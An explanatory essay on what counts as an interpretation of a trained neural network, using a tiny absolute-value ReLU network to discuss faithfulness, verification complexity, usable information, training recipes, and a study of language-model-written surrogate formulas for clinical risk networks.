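# What counts as an interpretation of a trained model

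## Parameters, theories and second descriptions

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain how trained models arrive at their outputs. Anyone who has a copy of a model can read every number in it and, given enough time, recompute any of its outputs by hand. Yet the people who train large models usually cannot state in general terms what those models do. Researchers therefore look for another description of the same model that is easier to work with, such as a formula or a few sentences of English. They call this description an interpretation, but they disagree about what it has to achieve.

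### Models, parameters and activations

A parameterised model is a function with adjustable numbers. For example, a weather model might take today's temperature, pressure and humidity at some location and return a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall. Its designers choose the architecture, which is what the model multiplies and adds, and in what order, but they leave the numbers it multiplies by adjustable. Those numbers are the parameters, also called weights, and θ (theta) stands for all of them together.

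Training sets the values of θ. In the usual method, gradient descent, a computer starts from random values, runs the model on past days whose rainfall is on record, measures the error (the "loss"), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps, often millions of times. Nobody picks the final values or writes down a rule for rain. Once training stops, the parameters and the architecture together determine the model's output for every input.

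Most current models are neural networks, which consist of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: relu(z) = max(0, z). A unit's output for a particular input is its activation, and the whole calculation from input to output is a forward pass. Parameters stay the same from one input to the next, while activations change.

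Here is a network small enough to follow by hand. It has one input x, two ReLU units and one output. The input weights are 1 and −1 and the output weights are 1 and 1, so θ = (1, −1, 1, 1) and

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x).

An obvious second description of this network is that it returns the absolute value of x, the size of the number without its sign. Three forward passes are consistent with this description.

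| Input x | First unit | Second unit | Network output | Absolute value of x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agreement on three inputs doesn't prove agreement on others, but a short argument covers every input. When x is positive, the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero. When x is negative, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −x, which is positive.

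### A definition of interpretation

Suppose a model M with parameters θ makes predictions about some system W, such as the weather. The parameters are a string in some language L1 (on a computer, binary digits that encode a list of numbers). We can read that string as a description of a theory T about W. The model acts according to T, so a person who understood T would understand the model. Interpreting T in a second language L2 means finding a description γ (gamma) of T in L2 that yields the same predictions as M. For the small network, L2 is school mathematics and γ is "the absolute value of x".

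Taken literally, this definition makes θ an interpretation of itself, but a useless one, because people can answer hardly any general questions about the model from a bare list of numbers. They want a γ they can reason with. So suppose L2 has rules of inference, which are the permitted steps from one statement to another, and let S be a general claim about the model that someone wants to settle. If S follows from γ by those rules, the derivation explains why S is true. Because θ and γ describe the same theory, S should also hold for the model.

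In the weather example, S might be the claim that the forecasts do not depend on how many people live at the location. Suppose the model receives the population figure along with its other readings, and γ turns out to be a formula for rainfall in terms of pressure, temperature and humidity. Population does not occur in the formula, so by ordinary algebra changing it cannot change the formula's value, and S is true. Without γ, one could still run the model on the same weather with many different population figures and compare the forecasts. That would be decent evidence, but only about the combinations tried.

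The same thing works for the small network. Let S be the claim that an input and its negative always give the same output. Because the absolute value of −x equals the absolute value of x, S follows in one line for infinitely many inputs.

### What the statements are for

Which language L2 is worth having depends on which statements S people want to settle, and they want them for quite different purposes.

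The most common reason to seek such a description is probably to learn whether a model will generalise, that is, whether it will give correct answers on inputs it did not see in training. If people already know a method that solves the task, they can write it in L2 and compare it with γ. Agreement between the two is good reason to expect correct answers throughout, and any difference shows where to look for failures. Suppose a network was trained to compute the absolute value using only positive numbers, and its γ turned out to be "return x unchanged". This differs from the known method on negative numbers, so those are the inputs to check. Without a known method, γ can still suggest inputs on which the model is likely to fail. Some would also take a simple γ as a sign that the model generalises and a complicated one as a sign that it does not, but that inference is much weaker.

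A related use of γ is to check a single answer. If an answer is hard to verify as a whole, γ may break it into steps that are easy to verify one at a time. γ may also reveal that the model departed from its usual procedure on this input, so that its past accuracy is not good evidence that this answer is right. If a model predicts something about W that no human theory predicts, T may contain knowledge that nobody has yet, and scientists could use γ to extract it.

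Engineers can also use γ when they change a model. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower set of examples, can change a model's behaviour without any interpretation. But it may change more than anyone intended, and comparing γ before and after could reveal unintended changes. Engineers could also speed up a model by removing whatever plays no part in γ. This is a weaker reason to want γ, because other methods take less work and need no understanding of the model, such as deleting weights that matter little (pruning) or storing all the weights with fewer digits (quantisation).

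Researchers also hope to predict which abilities a model will acquire if training continues. Outputs can be a poor guide to this, as Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*. They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on ten textbook problems such as binary addition and finding the shortest path through a graph. On six of the ten, the loss hardly improved over a wide range of training budgets and then dropped quickly. The team also fitted linear probes, which are simple statistical models that try to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. For addition, probes could recover the carry bits of the early digits before the loss dropped. To test whether the network used the carries, the team erased them from the activations of a network that added 16-bit numbers. The loss rose from less than a billionth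 to about 0.03, while a random erasure of the same kind barely changed it.

So part of the procedure was in place while the loss still looked flat. This doesn't amount to a forecast, because the team knew in advance which algorithm to look for, and many of the early features faded after the loss dropped.

### Two readings of "the theory"

The definition depends heavily on the word "theory", which has at least two meanings here. T could be the input-output function, the complete pairing of inputs with outputs, or it could be the procedure by which the model computes outputs from inputs.

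One description of the small network is that it takes the positive part of x and the positive part of −x and adds them. Another is that it squares x and then takes the positive square root. Both procedures give the absolute value of every real number, so if T is the input-output function, both descriptions interpret the network equally well. But if T is the procedure, the squaring description is false, because the network never squares anything.

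This matters once somebody changes the model's internals, even if its outputs were right before. Switching off the second unit of the small network, so that it always outputs zero, leaves the output for 3 unchanged but lowers the output for −2 from 2 to 0. A different network, with one ReLU unit and a direct connection from input to output, computes 2·relu(x) − x, which also equals the absolute value for every input. With its ReLU unit switched off, it still returns 2 for −2 but returns −3 for 3. "Absolute value" is a true description of both intact networks, but a person who had only that description could not have predicted either failure.

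*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) names the two standards. A description has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the model's internal steps. Under the paper's definition of this stricter standard, the intermediate values that the explanation gives for each layer must closely match the model's activations at that layer, over some distribution of input data. For the input 3, the positive-parts recipe gives the intermediate values 3 and 0, which are exactly the activations in the table. The squaring recipe gives 9, which no unit holds for that input.

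Both standards come in degrees, and both are relative to a set of inputs. The layer-by-layer test also requires agreement on units of measurement. If we double the input weights of the small network to 2 and −2 and halve the output weights to ½ and ½, the function stays the same, but for the input 3 the two units now hold 6 and 0. Read strictly, the positive-parts recipe no longer matches. Most people would say that the network follows the same procedure on a different scale, but this requires a rule for translating the quantities in the description into activations.

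An older distinction, from the neuroscientist David Marr, helps to place the two standards. Marr separated three levels at which one can analyse an information-processing machine: what it computes and why, what algorithm and representations it uses, and how the hardware carries the algorithm out. For a neural network, the hardware level is matrix multiplication on a chip, which people already understand essentially completely. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place explanatory faithfulness at the level of the algorithm. Most research in mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that studies the insides of networks, is also at this level. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) characterises this research as a search for the mechanisms by which a model works, which amounts to reading T as a procedure.

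That reading assumes that a network contains a definite procedure for a description to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the assumption with an argument that philosophers of science have long made about scientific theories. Successful networks make accurate predictions on new data, which would be a miracle if nothing inside them corresponded to the structure of the world. By the same reasoning, if an explanation of a network correctly predicts the activations at every layer, including when researchers intervene on them, it would be a strange coincidence for the explanation to be wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that a network has exactly one ideal internal explanation. The argument is a fair reason to expect some structure inside a model that generalises, but a much weaker reason to expect a single correct account of that structure, since two different accounts might predict the activations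 equally well.

How faithful γ must be depends on S. If γ gave the same outputs as the model on every possible input, it would answer any question about outputs, including how the model generalises, even if its steps differed from the model's. In practice, people compare the two on a sample of inputs. If their steps also match, that is a large part of the reason to expect the same outputs on untested inputs.

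### Interpretation as a relation between explanations

A description could pass both tests and still be far too long for anyone to follow. *What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) builds its account around this problem. Its main example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. The network's classification of an image can be deduced from a list of all its weights and connections, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the network assigns the most probable class. On a standard philosophical account, explaining an event means deducing it from laws and particular facts, so this list explains the classification, and would still do so if the network were a thousand times larger. But the explanation becomes harder to understand as the list grows, and understanding depends partly on the person. For Erasmus and colleagues, interpretation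 is therefore "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable", and its result is a second explanation.

Philosophers who tie explanation to its audience would object that a list nobody can follow explains nothing. The dispute is partly over the word "explanation", since both sides agree that the list leaves the important work to be done. The difference between this account and the definition in terms of θ and γ is more substantial. In that definition, γ is useful because it lets someone settle S, whereas here it is useful because a particular user can understand it more easily. A description can be useful in one way but not the other. A computer might derive S from a γ that no person can read, and a radiologist might find a description clear but be unable to derive anything from it.

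Erasmus and colleagues also sort interpretations by how they relate to the explanation they start from. A local interpretation covers only some of the cases. For example, if a network has learned the absolute value function, the simpler rule f(x) = x can replace it for positive inputs. An isomorphic interpretation keeps all the content but puts it in a different, hopefully more familiar form. An approximate interpretation replaces the network f with a simpler function g whose outputs are close to those of f, as measured, for instance, by the integral of (f(x) − g(x))² over the inputs.

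g is a surrogate if it is fitted to the outputs of f with no claim about f's internal steps. A typical surrogate is a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions about the input. A tree can imitate a network as closely as one likes, but Erasmus and colleagues point out that a tree imitating a useful network tends to become very large, and that cutting it down reduces accuracy.

The small network illustrates another problem with approximation. Suppose someone uses g(x) = x² as a surrogate for it on inputs between −1 and 1. The two never differ by more than ¼ there, and the integral of the squared difference is 1/15, which might pass for a decent fit. From g, one would correctly conclude that an input and its negative give the same output in the network. But one would also conclude that doubling the input quadruples the network's output, when it only doubles it.

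## The trivial description: the weights themselves

The absolute-value network's parameters, (1, −1, 1, 1), leave out nothing about its behaviour. If parameters count as an interpretation of themselves, the network already has one. The same is true of a language model with a trillion parameters, yet Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) notes that "all these numbers don't add up to an explanation". It is less obvious what they lack.

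### A proof of one output

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the trivial description of a network its "straightforward explanation". They define it as the trace of f(x), a step-by-step record of the forward pass on one input x. For the absolute-value network and the input 3, the trace has three lines:

- relu(1 × 3) = 3
- relu(−1 × 3) = 0
- 1 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 3

Each line of the trace follows by arithmetic from the weights, the input and the lines above it, so the trace is a formal proof that f(3) = 3.

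A proof can still be a poor explanation. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set four conditions for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability. It must concern the model itself and not the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the model, give a causal chain without gaps, and make testable predictions. The trace meets all four. To choose between valid explanations, they use "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They took these from several traditions in the philosophy of science and gave most of them a formula. The table lists the main virtues and how the straightforward explanation does on each.

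| Virtue | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation gives the observed data a high probability | Yes |
| Precision | Its predictions rule out most of what could have happened | Yes |
| Consistency | It contains no contradiction | Yes |
| Unification | It connects observations, beyond predicting each one separately | No |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, a short statement, or a short program that generates it | No |
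| Fruitfulness | It gives a high probability to data that nobody had when they made it | No |
| Hard to vary | No small edit to it would do equally well | No |
| Lawfulness | It appeals to general laws or principles | No |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues of a good explanation, and the straightforward explanation does badly on them.

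The trace for the input 3 rates poorly on fruitfulness because it gives no prediction for the input −7. But θ together with the architecture predicts the output for every input exactly, so the poor rating should not extend to θ. The same is true of unification, since a collection of traces treats each input separately, while θ is a single object that covers all of them. *Evaluating Explanations* seems to switch between the two, because it credits the straightforward explanation with accuracy and precision for being a complete representation of the model, which is true of θ but not of one trace. If the trivial description is θ, the criticisms that clearly apply are that it is long and easy to vary.

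### Many lists for one function

*Evaluating Explanations* defines an explanation as hard to vary if it is a local maximum of log(accuracy) minus complexity, so any small edit must make it less accurate or more complex without an offsetting gain. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that θ fails this test because slightly changing a single weight usually barely affects performance. For instance, changing the first weight of the absolute-value network from 1 to 1.01 raises the output for an input of 3 from 3 to only 3.03.

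Some edits to the weights, called parameter symmetries, leave the function unchanged. Swapping the two units turns θ into (−1, 1, 1, 1), but the sum of their outputs stays the same because the order of addition doesn't matter. Doubling a unit's input weight and halving its output weight, as before, also preserves the function, because relu(2x) = 2 relu(x). Doing this to the first unit alone gives (2, −1, ½, 1). Any positive number works in place of 2, so infinitely many lists describe the same function. Reordering alone allows about 3 × 10^64 arrangements of a layer of 50 units.

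In contrast, a change that looks minor can produce a completely different function. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses as a running example a network with two ReLU units whose output always equals its input. The weights (1, −1, 1, −1) give such a network, since relu(x) − relu(−x) = x.

| θ | Output for 3 | Output for −2 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | absolute value of x |
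| (−1, 1, 1, 1) | 3 | 2 | absolute value of x |
| (2, −1, ½, 1) | 3 | 2 | absolute value of x |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 3 | −2 | x |

The last list differs from the original in only one sign but gives a different function, while the two rewritings that preserve the function each change more numbers. Comparing two lists number by number is therefore a bad way to find out whether two networks have learned the same thing. Part of what θ records, such as the order of the units, is unrelated to what the model predicts.

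Large models probably contain much more redundancy than these exact symmetries account for. Quanta Magazine reports that some models have many separate clusters of components that do the same job. In some experiments, when researchers switched off one part of a model, other components changed their behaviour to take over its function.

### What it costs to derive a general statement

The statement S that f(x) = f(−x) for all x follows in one line from "absolute value". Proving S from traces requires checking each pair of inputs, x and −x, separately. A 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, which a computer could still check, but five such inputs have about 10^48 possible combinations.

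But S also follows from θ. Write out the function with −x in place of x:

f(−x) = relu(−x) + relu(x) = f(x).

That derivation also takes one line, so θ already contained everything needed for S. It is short because the network is tiny and a person can see that the two terms have swapped places. For a large network, we would need a method that doesn't depend on someone spotting such a pattern.

The obvious method is to split the problem into cases. A ReLU unit is either on, when it passes its input through, or off, when it returns zero. Once we fix which units are on, the whole network becomes a linear formula that we can handle with ordinary algebra. To check S, we feed x to one copy of the network and −x to another. The two copies have four units between them, so there are 2⁴ = 16 cases. If x is positive, one unit in each copy is on and both copies return x. If x is negative, the other two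 units are on and both copies return −x. The remaining 14 cases require x to be zero, where both copies return zero. The two outputs are equal in every case, so S is true.

With n units there are up to 2^n cases. At 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90.

Katz and colleagues argue that no method is likely to avoid this growth in general. They consider the problem of deciding whether a ReLU network has an input for which a given set of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs all hold. For example, does any input between 0 and 1 give an output above 5? They claim that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a suitable hint makes it quick to confirm a "yes" answer. It is NP-complete if, in addition, a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such fast method exists, though nobody has proved it.

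The proof translates a well-known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about weights. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the problem is to find out whether some choice of true and false makes all the clauses true together. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. One ReLU unit and some addition can then evaluate the clause:

y = 1 − relu(1 − (a + b + (1 − c))).

If all three parts of the clause are false, the inner sum is 0 and y = 0. If one or more are true, the sum is at least 1, the ReLU returns 0 and y = 1. The ReLU keeps y at 1 when two or three parts are true. Suppose a network has one such unit for every clause and adds up all the y's. Some input makes the total equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to answer every question of this kind about weights would therefore be a fast way to solve 3-SAT.

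The published proof has gaps, although the result still holds. A network's inputs are real numbers, so the proof must force them to be 0 or 1, or close to it. To do this, Katz and colleagues add units that compute relu(ε − x) + relu(x − 1 + ε) for a very small ε, and they require the result to lie between 0 and ε. But the result is 0 at x = ½, so this requirement doesn't force x to be near 0 or 1. The absolute-value network offers one way to close this gap. Two units can compute the absolute value of x − ½, and requiring this to equal ½ leaves only x = 0 and x = 1.

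The other gap is that Katz and colleagues use the satisfying input itself as the hint without limiting the length of its numbers. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that a real number can have any number of digits, so checking it is quick only if its length is limited, and supplies the missing limit. The pattern of on and off units also works as a hint, because the rest is then a linear problem that standard methods solve quickly. An earlier paper, *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), repairs both halves of the proof and shows that the problem is hard even for networks with one layer.

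General statements such as S are on the unfavourable side of this result because establishing one requires showing that no counterexample exists, and no known kind of evidence for this is always quick to check. Running the network on a single counterexample is enough to refute one.

NP-completeness describes the worst case, though, and many actual networks are easier. Katz and colleagues built a solver, Reluplex, that splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. They applied it to 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft, each with 300 ReLU units. They proved, for instance, that the networks always advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. They also checked whether small changes to an input could alter the advice. For one of the inputs tested, ruling this out took 6 seconds for the smallest range of changes and 14,560 seconds,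 about four hours, for the largest. To compare all pairs of nearby inputs, they put two copies of a network side by side, which is the form S has, and they succeeded only on small networks.

A second description does not remove the difficulty. If a method could quickly turn any ReLU network into a γ from which every statement of this kind quickly followed, it would also solve 3-SAT quickly, which is probably impossible. So for some networks, either γ is hard to find or S is still hard to derive from it. We can hope that trained networks are rarely like this, because their training data have structure that an arbitrary 3-SAT formula lacks. Even a γ that is hard to find can be worth finding if people use it to settle many statements.

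### Information that a limited reader can use

Information theory makes precise the claim that θ lacks no content. Claude Shannon measured information in bits, as the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. His measure does not depend on how much computation is needed to get from X to Y. The data processing inequality implies that processing X cannot increase the information it carries about Y. So a γ computed from θ alone cannot carry more Shannon information about the model than θ does.

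Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a limited one. They start from a set V of the prediction rules that the reader is able to apply. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average surprise, in bits, that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y without access to X. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise with access to X. The usable information is the difference:

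I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

If V contains every possible function, this measure is the same as Shannon's. For smaller sets, the data processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) gives the example of encryption. A reader who cannot break the cipher can predict nothing from an encrypted text. Decrypting the text increases the information this reader can use, although the message is the same.

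The same thing can happen with S. Suppose a network has two ReLU units with input weights 1 and −1, and each output weight is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. If the output weights are equal, the network computes |x| or −|x|, and S is true. If they differ, it computes x or −x, and S is false. The two cases are equally likely, so learning whether S is true gives one bit of information, and θ determines the answer.

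Suppose a reader can look at only one of the four weights. Whichever weight the reader picks, S is true in half of the remaining cases, so θ provides 0 bits of usable information. A reader who could apply logistic regression to all four weights would do no better, because no weighted sum of them separates the equal pairs from the unequal ones. With the formula, the first reader can get the whole bit by checking whether it contains an absolute value. The reader doesn't need to compare the two output weights because whoever wrote the formula already did.

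Usable information is a good account of what θ lacks, but it is hard to apply to people because nobody can write down the set V for a human mathematician. The measure also needs a population of models, or some other source of uncertainty, because S is either true or false for one fixed network. The measure is easier to apply when the reader is another program. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare the internal representations of networks. There, V limits the complexity of the functions that translate one network's activations into another's, because allowing functions of any complexity would make the comparison unrealistic.

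### A theory with its inner parts removed

One might blame the trouble on the hidden units and ask for a description that mentions only inputs and outputs. Philosophers of science had a similar idea about unobservable things such as electrons. In 1953 the logician William Craig proved a theorem that seemed to show that theories could do without them. The theorem applies to a theory whose vocabulary is divided into observational and theoretical terms. If a computer can list the theory's consequences, there is a second theory that uses only observational terms and has exactly the same observational consequences. The second theory also has a mechanical test for what counts as an axiom.

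For the small network, let x and f(x) be observational and let the activations h₁(x) and h₂(x) be theoretical. The original theory has three axioms:

- h₁(x) = relu(x)
- h₂(x) = relu(−x)
- f(x) = h₁(x) + h₂(x)

Craig's construction has two steps. A computer first derives the consequences of these axioms in some fixed order and keeps those that do not mention h₁ or h₂. This gives an endless list O₁, O₂, O₃ and so on, with entries such as "f(3) = 3". The new theory then has these axioms:

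- O₁
- O₂ and O₂
- O₃ and O₃ and O₃

and so on, with the nth entry repeated n times.

Repeating a sentence adds nothing to what it implies, so the new theory has the same observational consequences as the old one. The repetition makes it possible to check whether a given sentence is an axiom. With the plain list, someone checking a sentence might wait forever for it to appear. In Craig's version, a sentence that repeats "f(3) = 3" seven times can only be the seventh axiom, so the computer generates the list up to the seventh entry and compares the two.

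The result gives all the right outputs but has no internal steps, so it is behaviourally faithful but contains nothing that could be explanatorily faithful. It is also useless for settling S, because S would eventually appear on the list, but only after the computer had derived it from the original theory, including the hidden units.

Carl Hempel discussed the theorem in *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958). If theoretical terms connect observations, Craig's method seems to show that scientists can do without them, and if they don't, scientists have no need of them anyway. Hempel replied that theories support inductive inferences as well as deductive ones. In one of his examples, "white phosphorus" is a theoretical term, and the theory says that if something is white phosphorus, it smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and ignites at 30 °C. These statements would all hold if white phosphorus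 did not exist, so the only observational statements that follow from them by logic are logical truths, and Craig's method would leave nothing of the theory. Yet a chemist who finds that a sample smells of garlic and dissolves in turpentine has some reason to expect it to ignite at 30 °C.

In *Craig's Theorem* (1965), Hilary Putnam objected to the assumption that scientists want theories only for predicting observations. Scientists also want to talk about viruses and radio stars and find out more about them, which they can't do in a language that has no words for these things.

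Both replies apply fairly well to networks. Someone who knows that one unit handles positive inputs can reasonably guess what further training on positive inputs will change, though no statement about the network's present outputs implies that guess. And researchers who want to know what a unit does can't learn this from a description that never mentions units.

A description can be good even if it leaves out the hidden units. One example is "f(x) is x when x is at least 0, and −x otherwise". Every ReLU network has a finite description of this type, with one linear formula for each region of inputs. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the network's depth, and then the description is no easier to use than θ.

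### The training recipe

One can also describe a network by saying how to make it. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that this is currently the best understanding anyone has of trained networks. They point out that the code defining an object-recognition network can fit in under 100 lines, while the trained network has millions of weights. Students who are taught the code come to understand it, but nobody can explain how the weights distinguish a cat from a dog.

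Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network's knowledge of a complicated world may have no compact description, whereas its architecture, loss function and learning rule fit into a few equations. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. However many rules a player has learned, the remaining ones still contain a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising objects similarly depends on many arbitrary facts that no general principle would predict, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them. When they wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were not readable.

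Lillicrap and Kording also appeal to usefulness. Someone who knows the recipe for an image classifier can change it and build something else, while someone who has only the weights can do little except classify images. They suggest a demanding test for any better description. A useful "intermediate language" would let programmers write a powerful network directly, without training it.

One objection is that the recipe is incomplete without the training data, which Lillicrap and Kording accept cannot be communicated in any straightforward way. The ImageNet photographs take up far more space than the weights of a network trained on them. With the data included, the recipe is usually longer than the weights.

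But sometimes a short program generates the data. Suppose a script creates a network with one input and a million ReLU units, draws random numbers from a fixed seed, and trains the network to return their absolute values. The script might take up two kilobytes, while the two million weights it produces take up eight megabytes at 32 bits each. Running the script again on the same hardware and software should reproduce every digit of θ, so the script is a complete description of the network and about 4,000 times shorter than the weights.

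The script is nevertheless worse than θ for settling S. It mentions the absolute value, but only as the target of training, and a trained network usually misses its target by a little. To find out whether f(x) and f(−x) are equal, or differ by less than some tolerance, one would have to run the training and then analyse the two million weights, whereas starting from θ requires only the analysis.

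So a description can be short and complete but still unhelpful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the more familiar example of a zip file, which is shorter than the original but not obviously easier to understand. The script is also a problem for one of the measures of simplicity in *Evaluating Explanations*, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation. By this measure, the eight megabytes of weights are already simple, because the script generates them. The number of bits in the explanation as written is a better measure for this purpose, but the script would still score very well.

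Lillicrap and Kording could answer that they care about different statements. The recipe helps work out what would change if engineers used more data or another loss function, which cannot be worked out from θ alone. This seems right, but it means the recipe explains a whole family of networks rather than the particular one that somebody has trained. Their compression argument also counts only against a compact description that can do the whole task, such as recognising every kind of object. Many statements about a network need much less. For example, if every weight on the population input of a weather model is zero, its forecasts do not depend on population, however much incompressible detail the other weights contain.

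### Scoring a description by the work it saves

If the defect of θ is how much work it takes to use, one could measure that work directly. The 2025 blog post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* proposes a score that does roughly this. The score is meant to let AI systems do interpretability research, which requires a way to check progress without human judges.

The scoring has two stages. In the first, an interpretability method processes the model and produces some description of it, without access to the tasks in the test. In the second, a separate AI system, the assistant, attempts those tasks twice, once with the description and once without. The score for each task depends on two differences:

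- accuracy with the description minus accuracy without it
- computation without the description minus computation with it

The tasks are questions about the model's behaviour that take a lot of computation to answer by running it, but whose answers take little computation to check. One example is to estimate the best performance that anyone could get from the model by improving the prompt. Another is to predict how much each worked example in a prompt contributes to the result. The post's guess is that about 25 tasks would be enough. The first stage must not have access to the test tasks, because otherwise it could prepare the answers in advance. As a reader notes in a comment under the post, the other part of the method has no access to the model.

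For the absolute-value network, a task might be to find the largest output on inputs between −5 and 2. If the assistant is told that the network computes absolute value, it can answer 5 almost at once. Given the four weights instead, it can still find the answer with a little more work. This extra work would be greater for a large network, and it would lower the score. The training script would score even lower, because the assistant would have to train the network first. Craig's axioms would give the assistant individual outputs that it could have got by running the model.

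This way of scoring interpretations is attractive because it doesn't require deciding in advance what simplicity is. But the post reports no experiment, and the score has at least two weaknesses. It doesn't count the computation in the first stage, so a method could use that stage to build an enormous table of answers to every question that seems likely to come up. The post also gives a 25% chance that the winning methods will be collections of specialised networks that offer people no systematic insight, and another 15% chance that methods working purely from behaviour will beat interpretability on every task. It suggests that penalising the length of the description might prevent both.

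The other weakness is that the tasks concern only the model's inputs and outputs. A description that gets the outputs right by the wrong steps scores as well as one that gets the steps right, if it is equally quick to use. The squaring recipe for the small network, for instance, would get a perfect score for accuracy.

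## A clinical risk network rewritten as a simple formula

Surrogates are probably the easiest second descriptions to produce, because fitting one doesn't require looking inside the model. In *Computation, not weight access*, Liu and Yang (2026) asked language models to write surrogates for networks that predict whether a patient will die within a month of a brain haemorrhage. They had planted a known relationship in the training data of most of these networks, so they could check whether the surrogates contained it.

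### Twenty inputs and a planted rule

Each cohort has 20,000 simulated adults with bleeding from a burst aneurysm, and the larger networks receive 20 inputs per patient. Ten are clinical: age, sex, poor condition on admission, three features of the bleeding, hypertension, treatment of the aneurysm, urban residence and farming as an occupation. The other ten are invented laboratory values, l₁ to l₁₀, which range from 0 to 10 and have no medical meaning, so a language model can't guess their effects from medical knowledge.

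A formula sets each patient's log-odds of death, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of dying. Besides a clinical part that all cohorts share, it contains at most one planted relationship:

- a threshold, 0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0)
- an interaction, 1.6 × σ(l₅) × σ(l₈), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−2(x − 5))) climbs from about 0 to about 1 as x passes 5.

The threshold has no effect until l₃ exceeds 6. At l₃ = 9 it adds 2.7 to the log-odds, which turns a 10% risk of death into about 62%. The interaction raises the risk only if l₅ and l₈ are both high. Some cohorts have a half-strength version, and "null" cohorts have no planted relationship.

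Liu and Yang trained networks with 353 to 38,401 weights on these cohorts. The networks' units use tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1, instead of ReLU. The language model, in most runs OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had to explain a network, list any relationships that are not standard medical knowledge, and write a formula for the network's log-odds. The formula could contain linear terms (multiples of an input), hinge terms such as max(l₃ − 6, 0), and product terms such as l₅ × l₈.

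Two numbers measure how well a formula matches its network. R² is the share of the variation in the network's log-odds that the formula reproduces. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a formula no better than always giving the average, and negative for anything worse. The strength ratio is the strength of the planted relationship in the formula divided by its strength in the network. For the threshold, strength is the effect of raising l₃ from 5 to 9 minus the effect of raising it from 1 to 5. A straight line has strength 0 because both steps are equally long, while the planted rule has strength 2.7. For the interaction, strength is the effect of l₅ when l₈ is 8 minus its effect when l₈ is 2. A formula "recovers" the relationship if its strength has the right sign and is at least half the network's.

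A strength ratio of 1 doesn't guarantee that the interaction has the right shape. The product 0.044 × l₅ × l₈ has the same interaction strength as the planted rule, about 1.58. In the product, the effect of l₅ grows steadily as l₈ rises, but in the planted rule l₅ has almost no effect until l₈ gets close to 5.

### With and without the weights

In some runs the prompt contained all the weights and the language model had no tools. In "white-box" runs it had a calculator loaded with the weights and the network. In "black-box" runs the calculator could return the network's predictions but not its weights. Liu and Yang also compared a one-sentence system instruction with an explicit one, which told the language model to make a defensible choice wherever the task left something unspecified. The table gives Astra's results on networks with 3,457 weights, three runs per entry.

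| Condition | Threshold recovered | Interaction recovered | R², interaction network | R², null network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in prompt, short instruction | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 to 0.39 | −0.54 to 0.88 |
| Weights in prompt, explicit instruction | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0.36 to 0.86 | 0.84 to 0.90 |
| Calculator, white box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Calculator, black box | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.92 | 0.94 |

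Without tools, Astra was reliable only on small networks. It recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs when the network had 353 weights. In the failed runs on larger networks, it reported that it could not do the calculations it had planned, and it instead used the network's slope at a single point, a 60-year-old with every laboratory value at 5.

The slope was correct, but a slope at one point is a poor guide to the rest of the function. When l₅ and l₈ are both 5, the planted interaction contributes 0.4 to the log-odds and rises by 0.4 per unit of either value. A straight-line extension gives 4.4 when both values are 10, where the rule gives about 1.6, and −3.6 when both are 0, where the rule gives 0. A linear formula also has an interaction strength of zero, so it can't recover the planted interaction.

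With the calculator, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on null networks. The 18 black-box runs among these 60 are the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title. Their strength ratios were between 0.97 and 1.10, and they matched the white-box runs on the same networks.

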